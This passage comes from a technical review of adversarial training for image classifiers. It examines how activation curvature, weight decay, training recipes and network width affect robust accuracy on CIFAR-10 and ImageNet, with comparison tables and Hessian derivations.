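The same researchers found that smooth activations worked well only if they exempted batch normalisation's parameters from weight decay. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to mean zero and variance one over the current batch, then multiplies it by a learned γ and adds a learned β. In a Wide ResNet the result goes straight into the activation, so γ controls how widely the activation's inputs spread around β. Many training programs apply weight decay to γ and β along with the other weights, which pulls both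 towards zero.

The shapes of the activations may explain why this would hurt smooth functions more, though none of these studies tested this. ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so if its inputs become ten times smaller, its outputs do too, and the next convolution can compensate with larger weights. SiLU's shape depends on the scale of its inputs. For inputs of 3 and −3 it returns 2.86 and −0.14, close to ReLU's 3 and 0. For inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 it returns 0.052 and −0.048, which is almost a straight line with slope one half. If weight decay shrinks γ and β far enough, a SiLU layer does little more than halve its inputs, and a network of nearly linear layers can't fit complicated data.

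This would explain the higher training error that Xie and colleagues saw with SiLU and ELU on CIFAR-10. It also fits the trouble Pang and colleagues had with ELU, CELU and tanh at a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, since all three are nearly linear around zero. The results of Gowal and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because they used that weight decay for every activation and SiLU still performed best.

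No one has also tuned weight decay for each activation on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues trained all their ImageNet ResNet-50s with a weight decay of 1×10⁻⁴, the lowest of the three common CIFAR-10 values. Tuning would shrink the nine-point gain if ReLU needs more weight decay than that, as it does on CIFAR-10, and would enlarge the gain if the smooth activations need more.

### Longer training, weight averaging and extra data

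*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* also compared the activations under a more elaborate recipe, this time only on CIFAR-10. It again used TRADES but trained for 400 epochs with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it at test time. The smooth activations, particularly SiLU, did better than ReLU. The paper's simpler recipe had given the opposite result with the same loss and dataset.

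Apart from the differences in length and weight averaging, the longer recipe uses batches of 512 images instead of 128, a higher learning rate, a different form of momentum and an attack that starts with much larger steps. All of these changed together, so the results show that the recipe matters but not which part of it helped SiLU.

Gowal and colleagues varied two of these parts separately, though only with ReLU. Doubling the training time from 200 to 400 epochs without weight averaging lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.6 points, while weight averaging without longer training raised it by about 1.5 points. They also found that averaged weights hold their best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, whereas ordinary weights peak briefly after a cut in the learning rate and then decline. Weight averaging could therefore make activation comparisons fairer, because the results would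 depend less on when each network peaks. Testing whether SiLU benefits more from averaging than ReLU does would require training both activations with and without it.

Gowal and colleagues measured the effect of only one ingredient, extra data, for all six activations. With 500,000 additional images, SiLU's gain over ReLU rose from 0.60 to 1.13 points and GELU's went from −0.14 to +0.96. GELU's change is about three times the noise in such a difference, while SiLU's is small enough to be chance. Softplus and ELU fell further behind ReLU, so extra data didn't favour smooth activations as a group.

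SiLU and GELU may let a network fit its training set better, which would help only when there is enough data to prevent overfitting. If so, ImageNet, with over a million images, would show the largest gains. In an ImageNet experiment by Xie and colleagues, smoothing the gradient for the weight update lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59 and raised robust accuracy, which fits this explanation, although robust overfitting also occurs on ImageNet.

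Bai and colleagues also found that the recipe matters. Their transformer, DeiT-S, uses GELU by default and matched the ResNet-50 with GELU when each network had its own recipe. When they trained DeiT-S with the usual ResNet recipe, which has a different optimiser and no strong data augmentation, its accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. That is about the level of the ResNet-50 with ReLU, so GELU brought no visible advantage for DeiT-S with this recipe.

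The transformer's own recipe also needed an adjustment. At first, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard to learn. Bai and colleagues then increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised accuracy to about 44%. Without this change, the transformer would have appeared far less robust than the ResNet.

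Because results depend on the recipe, some researchers have studied architecture without adversarial training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, argue that adversarial training makes it hard to see what the architecture contributes. They ran an evolutionary search, trained the candidate networks in the ordinary way and selected those that best combined clean accuracy with resistance to a one-step attack. After adversarial training, their best network reached about 40% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, some ten points below the ReLU WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues under a comparable evaluation. The comparison isn't controlled, since the networks differ in size and recipe, but it gives little reason to expect that a good architecture for ordinary training will also be good for adversarial training.

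### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons in which only the activation changed, or only the activation and its weight decay. Gains are in points of robust accuracy over ReLU, with the test attack in brackets.

| Study | Dataset | Network | Attack steps in training | Recipe | Extra data | Gain over ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1 | 100 epochs | none | SiLU +9.3 (PGD-200) |
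| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1 | 100 epochs | none | GELU +9.1 (AutoAttack) |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1 | 16 epochs from pretrained weights | none | GELU +1.5 (PGD attacks from AutoAttack, 1,000 images) |
| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1 | one step of size 8/255 | none | softplus +2.3, GELU +0.7; SiLU and ELU worse than ReLU (AutoAttack) |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 110 epochs | none | softplus +0.7, GELU −1.4 (PGD-10) |
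| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 / WRN-34-20 | 10 | 110 epochs, standard loss | none | softplus +0.5 / +0.4 (AutoAttack) |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 / WRN-34-20 | 10 | 110 epochs, TRADES, limit 8/255 | none | softplus +0.1 / −0.2 (AutoAttack) |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 10 | 200 epochs, early stopping | none | SiLU +0.6, GELU −0.1, softplus −0.2 (combined suite) |
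| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 10 | 400 epochs' worth of CIFAR-10 images, early stopping | 500,000 images | SiLU +1.1, GELU +1.0, softplus −0.6 (combined suite) |
| *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | residual networks of many sizes | 10 (7 on Tiny-ImageNet) | TRADES, 100 epochs, weight decay tuned per activation | none | no gain in most cases |
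| *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* | CIFAR-10 | residual networks of many sizes | 10 | TRADES, 400 epochs, weight averaging | none | SiLU ahead |

### Which differences could explain the reversals

For four of the differences between these studies, a single team has compared activations under both conditions. Weight decay, together with the exemption for batch normalisation, changed how well smooth activations did. SiLU moved ahead of ReLU under the longer recipe with weight averaging. Extra data clearly helped GELU and may have helped SiLU. Larger networks gained less from SiLU on ImageNet and less from softplus on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 differences are close to the noise.

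No study has run such a test on the number of attack steps in training. This number separates the studies almost perfectly, and every gain above 1.2 points in the table comes from one-step training, as the original argument against ReLU would predict. Settling the matter would require training ReLU and SiLU networks with one, two, five and ten steps while keeping everything else fixed.

The available evidence suggests that the number of attack steps is only part of the explanation. When Xie and colleagues smoothed ReLU's gradient in a one-step attack, accuracy under attack fell by a further 0.7 points on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, from 48.7% to 48.0%, and by a further 4.0 points on an ordinarily trained network. ReLU's kink thus hinders a one-step attack much less after adversarial training. Most of the gain in their training experiment came from smoothing ReLU's gradient in the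 weight update, which adding attack steps does not do.

One-step training on CIFAR-10 is also unstable. Gowal and colleagues trained the ReLU WRN-28-10 with different numbers of attack steps, adjusting the step size each time. Robust accuracy was 33.5% with one step, 47.8% with two and 50.8% with ten. They note that training with fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking unless one takes special care. Xie and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 check in this regime, where changing the activation might decide whether training works at all. Their 2.3-point gain for softplus and the failure of SiLU may therefore be weak evidence about ten-step training.

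In the same experiment, going from ten attack steps to sixteen gained 0.5 points, about as much as switching from ReLU to SiLU did without extra data, but it required 17 gradient computations per update instead of 11. SiLU takes slightly more compute than ReLU but adds no gradient computations.

The dataset may also matter, though the evidence is indirect. If more classes or more varied images were enough to give smooth activations an advantage, some of it should have appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but under the basic recipe it mostly did not. Those experiments also differ from the ImageNet ones in the loss, the number of attack steps and the perturbation limit. Separating the effect of the dataset from that of using fewer attack steps, which ImageNet's size encourages, would require a ten-step comparison on full ImageNet.

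## Is it smoothness that matters, or how sharply the activation bends?

Smoothness can't explain why SiLU sometimes beats ReLU on CIFAR-10 while softplus and ELU often do worse than ReLU, since all three are smooth. Some researchers have therefore turned to activation curvature, the largest absolute value of the activation's second derivative, written max |σ''|. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, so a high activation curvature means a sharp bend.

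### Computing the curvature

Softplus with parameter α has slope s = sigmoid(αx) and second derivative α·s·(1 − s). The second derivative peaks at x = 0, where s = 1/2, so the activation curvature is α/4. For x·sigmoid(αx), the second derivative also peaks at zero, and the curvature is α/2. Plain SiLU is the case α = 1, with a curvature of 0.5. GELU's second derivative is (2 − x²)·φ(x), which also peaks at zero, so its curvature is 2φ(0) ≈ 0.80. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so its curvature is unbounded.

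The table adds Mish, which is x·tanh(softplus(x)), and LiSHT, which is x·tanh(x). The last column gives the largest vertical distance between each curve and ReLU.

| Activation | Activation curvature | Largest distance from ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| softplus (α = 1) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| ELU (α = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LiSHT | 2.0 | unbounded |
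| softplus (α = 28) | 7.0 | 0.025 |
| x·sigmoid(14x) | 7.0 | 0.020 |
| ReLU | unbounded | 0 |

Raising α in softplus or x·sigmoid(αx) sharpens the bend and also brings the whole curve closer to ReLU, so varying α can't separate the two effects.

Moreover, the parameter α only changes the scale. Softplus with α = 28 equals plain softplus applied to 28 times the input, divided by 28. In a network with batch normalisation before each activation, plain softplus could therefore compute exactly the same function if training made the batch normalisation parameters 28 times larger and the weights after the activation 28 times smaller. Activation curvature thus doesn't limit which functions such a network can represent. It can only affect which of them training finds, because the batch normalisation parameters start at a fixed scale and weight decay may pull them towards zero.

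### Low curvature and overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked whether curvature affects robust overfitting, the loss of robust test accuracy late in training. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with PGD-10 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, and tested it using PGD-20 with five restarts. They held out 10% of the training images to choose the early-stopping checkpoint. The table gives their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

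| Activation | Curvature | Training images, last epoch | Test images, last epoch | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 33 points with ReLU to 7 with SiLU, almost entirely because accuracy on the training images fell. On test images at the last epoch, ReLU, GELU, Mish and SiLU were within 0.4 points of each other. With early stopping, ReLU was 1.7 points ahead of SiLU. SiLU lost only 0.5 points between its best checkpoint and its last one, so its result depends much less than ReLU's on when training stops.

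On CIFAR-100, where overfitting is worse, that stability mattered more. ReLU fell from 25.9% at its best checkpoint to 18.8% at the end of training, while SiLU fell from 25.8% to 24.3%. SiLU was therefore 5.5 points ahead at the last epoch, but the two were nearly equal with early stopping.

To vary curvature within one family, Singla and colleagues trained networks with x·sigmoid(αx) at five values of α, giving curvatures from 0.25 to 5. As curvature increased, robust accuracy rose from 47.0% to 89.2% on training images and from 45.2% to 50.6% on test images, where it rose at every step. Low curvature therefore reduced overfitting mainly by making the network fit the training images less, and the sharpest function of the five was the most robust. With early stopping, that function beat ReLU by 0.33 points of robust accuracy, which could be chance, and by 1.24 points of clean accuracy.

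They also tested whether the effect needs smoothness, using leaky ReLU with several slopes k for negative inputs. Leaky ReLU has a kink at zero unless k = 1. With k = 0.5, the gap between training and test accuracy was 4 points, compared with 33 for ReLU and 38 for k = −0.2, so a function with a kink can prevent overfitting as well as SiLU does. They used the jump in slope, |1 − k|, as an approximate curvature, but the jump measures how much the slope changes, whereas max |σ''| measures how quickly it changes. This distinction helps explain LiSHT, which had a larger gap than ReLU despite its finite curvature. LiSHT's slope goes from about −1 to about 1, twice the change in ReLU's.

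Their theoretical argument for low curvature concerns the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the image. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx), it is

$$\nabla_x^2 f = W^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(Wx)\odot v\big)\,W$$

so a larger σ'' can make the output bend more as the image changes. They combined this with an existing bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. Suppose the output must rise by c to cross the decision boundary, the gradient has length g, and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is ν. The smallest perturbation, in ordinary Euclidean length, is then at least

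$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = g = 1, the bound is 1 as ν approaches 0 and falls to 0.5 at ν = 4. In their trained ResNet-18s, the largest eigenvalue was indeed higher for activations with higher curvature. But the bound favours low curvature only if c and g stay the same. A network that fits its training data poorly tends to have a smaller c, which may be why robust accuracy rose with curvature in their sweep.

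### Activations that learn their own curvature

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, made the activation function's shape trainable. They first varied the shape parameter α by hand in networks trained without adversarial examples, using attacks weak enough that these networks could partly resist them. Robustness rose as α increased above 1 and then fell, for softplus and more clearly for x·sigmoid(αx).

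They then made α a learnable parameter, shared by every activation in the network, and trained adversarially with PGD-10. They also introduced PSSiLU, x·(sigmoid(αx) − b)/(1 − b), whose second learnable parameter, b, allows positive outputs for negative inputs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone and on CIFAR-10 plus six million images from a generative model.

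| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With 6 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| softplus, α = 1 | 44.41% | 49.14% |
| softplus, α learned | 46.68% | 60.94% |
| SiLU | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| x·sigmoid(αx), α learned | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 48.26% | 61.96% |

With synthetic data, learning a single parameter raised softplus by 11.8 points, from ten points below ReLU to 1.7 above it. Across several networks and datasets, softplus and x·sigmoid(αx) moved towards the shape of ReLU during training, so their curvature increased. Dai and colleagues did not search for a best curvature, but they found the same direction of improvement as Singla and colleagues did in their sweep.

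Their results also show that performance depends on more than the activation's final shape. The parameter b in PSSiLU ended near zero, which makes the function nearly identical to x·sigmoid(αx). Yet with synthetic data, PSSiLU beat the version that learned only α by 1.6 points on the WRN-28-10 and 3.0 on a ResNet-18. They suggest that the extra parameter helps training reach a better solution.

Most networks were trained once, and checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on the test set, which inflates all the scores slightly. Because this was done for every activation, the comparisons should be less affected than the absolute scores.

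### A peak between 4 and 10

The most systematic study is Yu, Su and Zhu's *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They started from softplus with parameter α, took its derivative and multiplied it by x to get x·sigmoid(αx), then did the same again to get a more complicated curve with a curvature of α. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three functions, varying α from 1 to 50, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

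At the same α, the three forms gave quite different robust accuracies. When Yu and colleagues plotted the results against activation curvature instead of α, the three curves nearly coincided for curvatures below 15. Robust accuracy rose until curvature reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and fell at higher curvatures.

They then changed one element of the set-up at a time, mostly with x·sigmoid(αx). The peak stayed between 4 and 10 when they

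- replaced the ResNet-18 with a WRN-28-10, training both with TRADES;
- trained the ResNet-18 with TRADES or with DKL, which modifies the Kullback–Leibler term in the loss, instead of the original method, DAJAT;
- replaced CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAJAT, which trains on a lightly altered copy of each image together with heavily altered copies, using separate batch normalisation for the two kinds. It also uses a TRADES loss and weight averaging, and it shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the loss before computing each update.

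The table compares the three forms, all tuned to a curvature of 7, with common activations. All the networks are ResNet-18s that Yu and colleagues trained with DAJAT on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·sigmoid(14x) | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| softplus, α = 28 | 7.0 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| third form, α = 7 | 7.0 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
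| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | unbounded | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |

The best function beat ReLU by 3.4 points of robust accuracy and 2.0 points of clean accuracy, although its output is always within 0.02 of ReLU's. It beat SiLU by 6.7 points and differs from SiLU only in the constant 14.

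Yu and colleagues list a curvature of 0.362 for Mish, which must be an error because the function's second derivative at zero is 0.64. With the corrected value, robust accuracy rises with curvature from SiLU to Mish to GELU, as their account predicts. But curvature can't be the only feature of the shape that matters, because ELU has a higher curvature than GELU and is 8.6 points less robust. ELU's outputs also go down to −1 for negative inputs, much further than those of the other functions.

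An earlier paper from the same group, *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported nearly the same optimum. Its activation is softplus with parameter α, written as (1/α)·log(1 + e^(−αx)) + x, with large inputs clipped. On a ResNet-18 trained for 400 epochs, the best value was α = 36, a curvature of 9, which gave 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. SiLU's accuracy is given as 47.45% in the text but 49.36% in a caption. At α = 36 the clipping limit is about 1.85, low enough to affect some units, so the gain might not come from curvature alone. *RCR-AF* attributed the gain to a reduction in Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and did not discuss curvature.

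### The proposed mechanism

Yu and colleagues explain the peak through the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Large entries mean the loss rises steeply when the weights move a little, and earlier research has linked such sharp minima to poor performance on test data. Singla and colleagues used a different Hessian, which concerns changes to the image.

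Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, f = Σ vᵢσ(zᵢ), where zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ, and let the loss be ½(f − y)². The derivative of f with respect to the weight wᵢⱼ is vᵢσ'(zᵢ)xⱼ, so the derivative of the loss is (f − y)·vᵢσ'(zᵢ)xⱼ. Both factors depend on wᵢⱼ. Differentiating again with the product rule gives the diagonal entry of the Hessian:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2} = \big(v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2$$

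The first term depends on the activation's slope. The second contains its curvature, σ'', multiplied by the prediction error f − y. If vᵢ and xⱼ are both 1, the unit's input is 0, its slope there is ½ and the error is ½, then the entry is 0.25 + 0.5·σ''. This is 0.5 for SiLU (σ'' = 0.5), 3.75 when σ'' = 7 and 25.25 when σ'' = 50. Adversarial training leaves larger errors than ordinary training, so the second term should matter more in adversarially trained networks.

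The second term can be positive or negative, so entries could cancel in a simple sum. Yu and colleagues therefore squared the diagonal entries, averaged them over all the weights and took the square root. In ResNet-18s, this quantity followed a U-shaped curve against activation curvature and was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10, the range in which robust accuracy peaked.

The formula accounts for only the high-curvature side of the U. Higher curvature makes the peak of σ'' taller but narrower, so fewer units contribute. For softplus with α = 28, σ'' stays above half its maximum only for inputs within about 0.06 of zero. The measure still grows because σ'' is squared, so the peak's greater height outweighs its narrowing. Nothing in the formula makes the measure grow when curvature falls below 4. Yu and colleagues attribute the low-curvature side to a loss of expressive power. But a low-curvature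 network can represent the same functions by rescaling its parameters, so the cause is more likely to be that training doesn't reach them.

They measured the Hessian only in networks they had trained in the ordinary way, on unaltered images. By the end of ordinary training, a ResNet-18 makes very small errors on its training images. The formula multiplies σ'' by this error, so the proposed mechanism should be weakest in the networks they measured. They did not measure the Hessian in the networks whose robustness they wanted to explain, which have larger errors.

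Rescaling can also lower the measure without changing the network's predictions. If the parameters before an activation grow by some factor and the weights after it shrink by the same factor, with α adjusted to match, the predictions stay the same but the Hessian entries change. The derivation assumes a fully connected network with a squared loss. For more than two hidden layers, it is an approximation because it leaves out the interactions between units in the same layer.

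### Checking the 3.4-point gain

Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting and describe no validation set, so they appear to have chosen the curvature of 7 from test accuracy. If the noise in their results is similar to the 0.25 points that Gowal and colleagues measured on a WRN-28-10, the best of 50 equally good settings would score about half a point above the average by luck, which is far too little to explain a gain of 3.4 points. The three tuned forms also roughly repeat the same experiment, and their robust accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other.

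The ReLU baseline is sound for this recipe. Addepalli and colleagues reported 51.48% for a ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT for 110 epochs, close to the 51.37% in the comparison. They also reported 52.50% with 200 epochs and more attack steps. The tuned activation would lead that figure by 2.3 points, though its result might also improve with longer training.

The tuning was uneven. The new functions had a sweep over α, while ReLU, GELU and SiLU each had one run under a recipe that Addepalli and colleagues had developed for standard networks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that the best weight decay differs between activations, so a fair test would choose a weight decay for each activation on a validation set and repeat the best settings with several seeds.

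There is less evidence for the upper end of the range than for the lower end. Softplus reaches a curvature of only 12.5 because α was limited to 50, so the decline beyond 10 shows mainly in the other two functions. The decline is still plausible, because softplus and x·sigmoid(αx) both approach ReLU as α grows, and ReLU did worse.

In ordinary training, softplus with an adjustable α took 7% longer than ReLU, and x·sigmoid(αx) took 18% longer. The third form took 51% longer and used three times the memory, but was no more robust.

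### When plain SiLU wins

The measurements of Singla and colleagues and Yu and colleagues largely agree, although their findings sound opposed. In Singla and colleagues' sweep, robust test accuracy rose with curvature up to 5, which is within the range where Yu and colleagues found that it peaked. Singla and colleagues emphasised the gap between training and test accuracy, which low curvature does shrink.

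The size of the effect varies a lot. Replacing SiLU with x·sigmoid(10x) gained 1.7 points for Singla and colleagues, while replacing it with x·sigmoid(14x) gained 6.7 points under DAJAT. DAJAT's stronger data augmentation and weight averaging may explain the larger gain. They already limit overfitting, so a low-curvature activation has less overfitting to prevent but still fits the data less well. Dai and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. On a WRN-28-10, SiLU beat ReLU by 1.5 points without extra data but lost by 4.2 points with six million synthetic images. On a ResNet-18, however, SiLU stayed 0.4 points ahead even with the synthetic images.

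If robust accuracy peaks at intermediate curvature, SiLU's curvature is below the peak and ReLU's is above it, so either could be more robust, depending on the training recipe. SiLU's wins over ReLU in some CIFAR-10 studies are therefore consistent with such a peak but don't support it, because wins for ReLU would be consistent with it too. A stronger test is whether a function with a curvature between 4 and 10 beats both.

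The ImageNet results of Xie and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a fixed optimum. SiLU (curvature 0.5) was more robust than their parametric softplus (curvature 2.5), which was more robust than ReLU. Across these three activations, robust accuracy rises as curvature falls, whereas the CIFAR-10 curves would put softplus with α = 10 well above SiLU.

Rescaling may explain this. A unit's behavior depends on α multiplied by the typical size of its inputs, so the best α would be higher where weight decay shrinks those inputs. Xie and colleagues used a fifth of the weight decay that Singla and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so a lower curvature would suit their networks. If this is right, the range from 4 to 10 is specific to a family of CIFAR training recipes. None of these studies tested this by sweeping α at several weight decays.

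Other groups have found smaller gains over ReLU than the group that proposed the 4-to-10 range. Dai and colleagues compared ReLU with learned softplus and learned x·sigmoid(αx) in six settings without extra data, at the usual kind of perturbation limit. Under AutoAttack, the twelve gains over ReLU ranged from −0.1 to +2.3 points and averaged about one point. Pang and colleagues found almost no gain from softplus on Wide ResNets, though their softplus had a curvature of 2.5, which is below the proposed range.

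## Does a wider network become more robust?

A wider network is usually more robust than a narrower one of the same depth, and widening often helps far more than any change of activation. But the gain shrinks as networks grow, and a poorly chosen weight on the robust penalty can hide the remaining gain. On CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, widening a 34-layer Wide ResNet from a width factor of k = 1 to k = 5 added at least 6.6 points of robust accuracy. Widening it from 5 to 10 changed robust accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.9 points, depending on the penalty weight and the attack. With standard adversarial training, widening from 5 to 10 lowered robust accuracy at four of five penalty weights.

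### Networks too small for adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues expected that robust classifiers would need larger networks because their decision boundaries are more complicated. A straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the small squares of permitted perturbations around them. A robust classifier has to bend its boundary around the squares.

They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and let attacks change each pixel by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They then doubled all these sizes repeatedly. When trained with PGD, the small networks gave every image the same label, which no attack can change but which is useless for classification. Ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers.

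On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version ten times wider.

| | Original network | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: clean accuracy | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training: accuracy under PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training: clean accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training: accuracy under PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training: final loss on attacked training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

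Without adversarial training, widening the network gave almost no protection against PGD. With adversarial training, the wider network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under PGD. The share of correctly classified images that remained correctly classified under attack fell from 55.0% to 52.5%.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) went further, arguing that capacity does not bring real robustness. In its experiments, widening a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers gave no benefit under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which works on the difference between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. But it agreed with Mądry and colleagues that wider networks better resist adversarial examples built on a different network.

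Robust overfitting may be another reason for the small gain. The training loss in the table shows that the wide network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, yet it failed on more than half of the attacked test images. Rice and colleagues later varied the width of a Wide ResNet. Increasing k from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the last checkpoint. The wider network also overfitted, losing 7.0 points after its peak, compared with 8.2 for the narrower one.

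The final networks also showed double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The second fall began at about k = 5, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images. Near that width, a wider network can therefore do better or worse than a narrower one if both train to the end. Singla and colleagues saw double descent with ReLU but not with SiLU, and a SiLU network with k = 4 did as well as a ReLU network with k = 15. They concluded that low-curvature activations may be of little use in very wide networks.

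### Correct predictions and stable predictions

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, asked which part of the training loss improves with width. They wrote adversarial training as a clean loss plus a weighted penalty:

$$L(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[L(x+\delta) - L(x)\big]$$

With β = 1 (their paper writes this weight as λ), the two clean terms cancel and the formula is standard adversarial training. Replacing the bracket with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives TRADES. When they trained WRN-34-1 and WRN-34-10 with TRADES at β = 6, the wider network had a lower clean loss but a higher penalty, so its predictions changed more under attack.

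They then split robust accuracy in the same way. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Clean accuracy is the share of images that meet the first condition. Perturbation stability, as they call it, is the share that meet the second, whether the prediction is right or wrong. They estimated stability with PGD-20, and it fell with each increase in width across networks with k = 1, 3, 5 and 10.

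Their results for TRADES at β = 6, averaged over three runs, show how the two can cancel. The table converts their percentages into counts out of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

| Test images | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the prediction survives the attack (robust) | 4,781 | 5,445 | 5,418 |
| Correct, but the attack changes the prediction | 2,845 | 2,999 | 3,072 |
| Wrong, and the prediction stays the same | 2,152 | 1,382 | 1,307 |
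| Wrong, and the attack changes the prediction | 222 | 174 | 203 |
| Clean accuracy (first two rows) | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% |
| Perturbation stability (first and third rows) | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |

When the width doubled from k = 5 to k = 10, the network classified 46 more images correctly, but 102 fewer predictions were stable. The number of robust images fell by 27, or 0.27 percentage points, which is less than the spread of 0.39 points between runs at k = 10. Judged by robust accuracy alone, doubling the width appears to have had no effect.

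The counts also show a weakness in the stability measure. PGD raises the loss on the correct label, so it seldom changes a prediction that is already wrong. About 90% of wrong predictions count as stable, and narrow networks make more of them. From k = 1 to k = 5, measured stability fell by 1.1 points, but the share of correct predictions that survived the attack rose from 62.7% to 64.5%, then fell to 63.8% at k = 10. So with TRADES, most of the fall in stability across this range is because the wider networks make fewer mistakes.

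Results from standard adversarial training more clearly support the claim that wider networks are easier to disturb. At β = 1, the share of correct predictions that survived attack fell from 62.1% at k = 1 to 59.3% at k = 5 and 58.5% at k = 10. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, trained with the same loss, showed the same trend.

### Why a wider network might be less stable

Wu and colleagues explain the fall in stability using the local Lipschitz constant, which here is the largest input gradient of the loss within the perturbation limit. If this constant is G, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most εG, so the penalty is also at most εG. They proved that the gradient is at most of order √(mH) for a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each. Making the network ten times wider raises this bound by a factor of about 3.2.

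A higher upper bound does not show that the gradient itself grows. The proof also requires the weights to stay very close to their random starting values, and it covers only tiny perturbations measured in Euclidean length. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) derives a different pattern for a related measure of sensitivity, which first rises and then falls with width under one kind of training. Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence: they recorded the largest input gradient among the ten attack steps throughout TRADES training, and it was generally larger in wider networks.

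### Raising the penalty weight with width

If extra width raises clean accuracy but reduces stability, a larger β should shift the balance back toward stability. Researchers had usually tuned β on a small network such as ResNet-18 and reused the value on wide ones, because training a wide network takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues instead trained each width with six values of β. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 for TRADES.

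| β | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 9 | **48.01%** | 55.34% | 55.29% |
| 12 | 47.87% | **55.61%** | 55.98% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | **56.43%** |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% |

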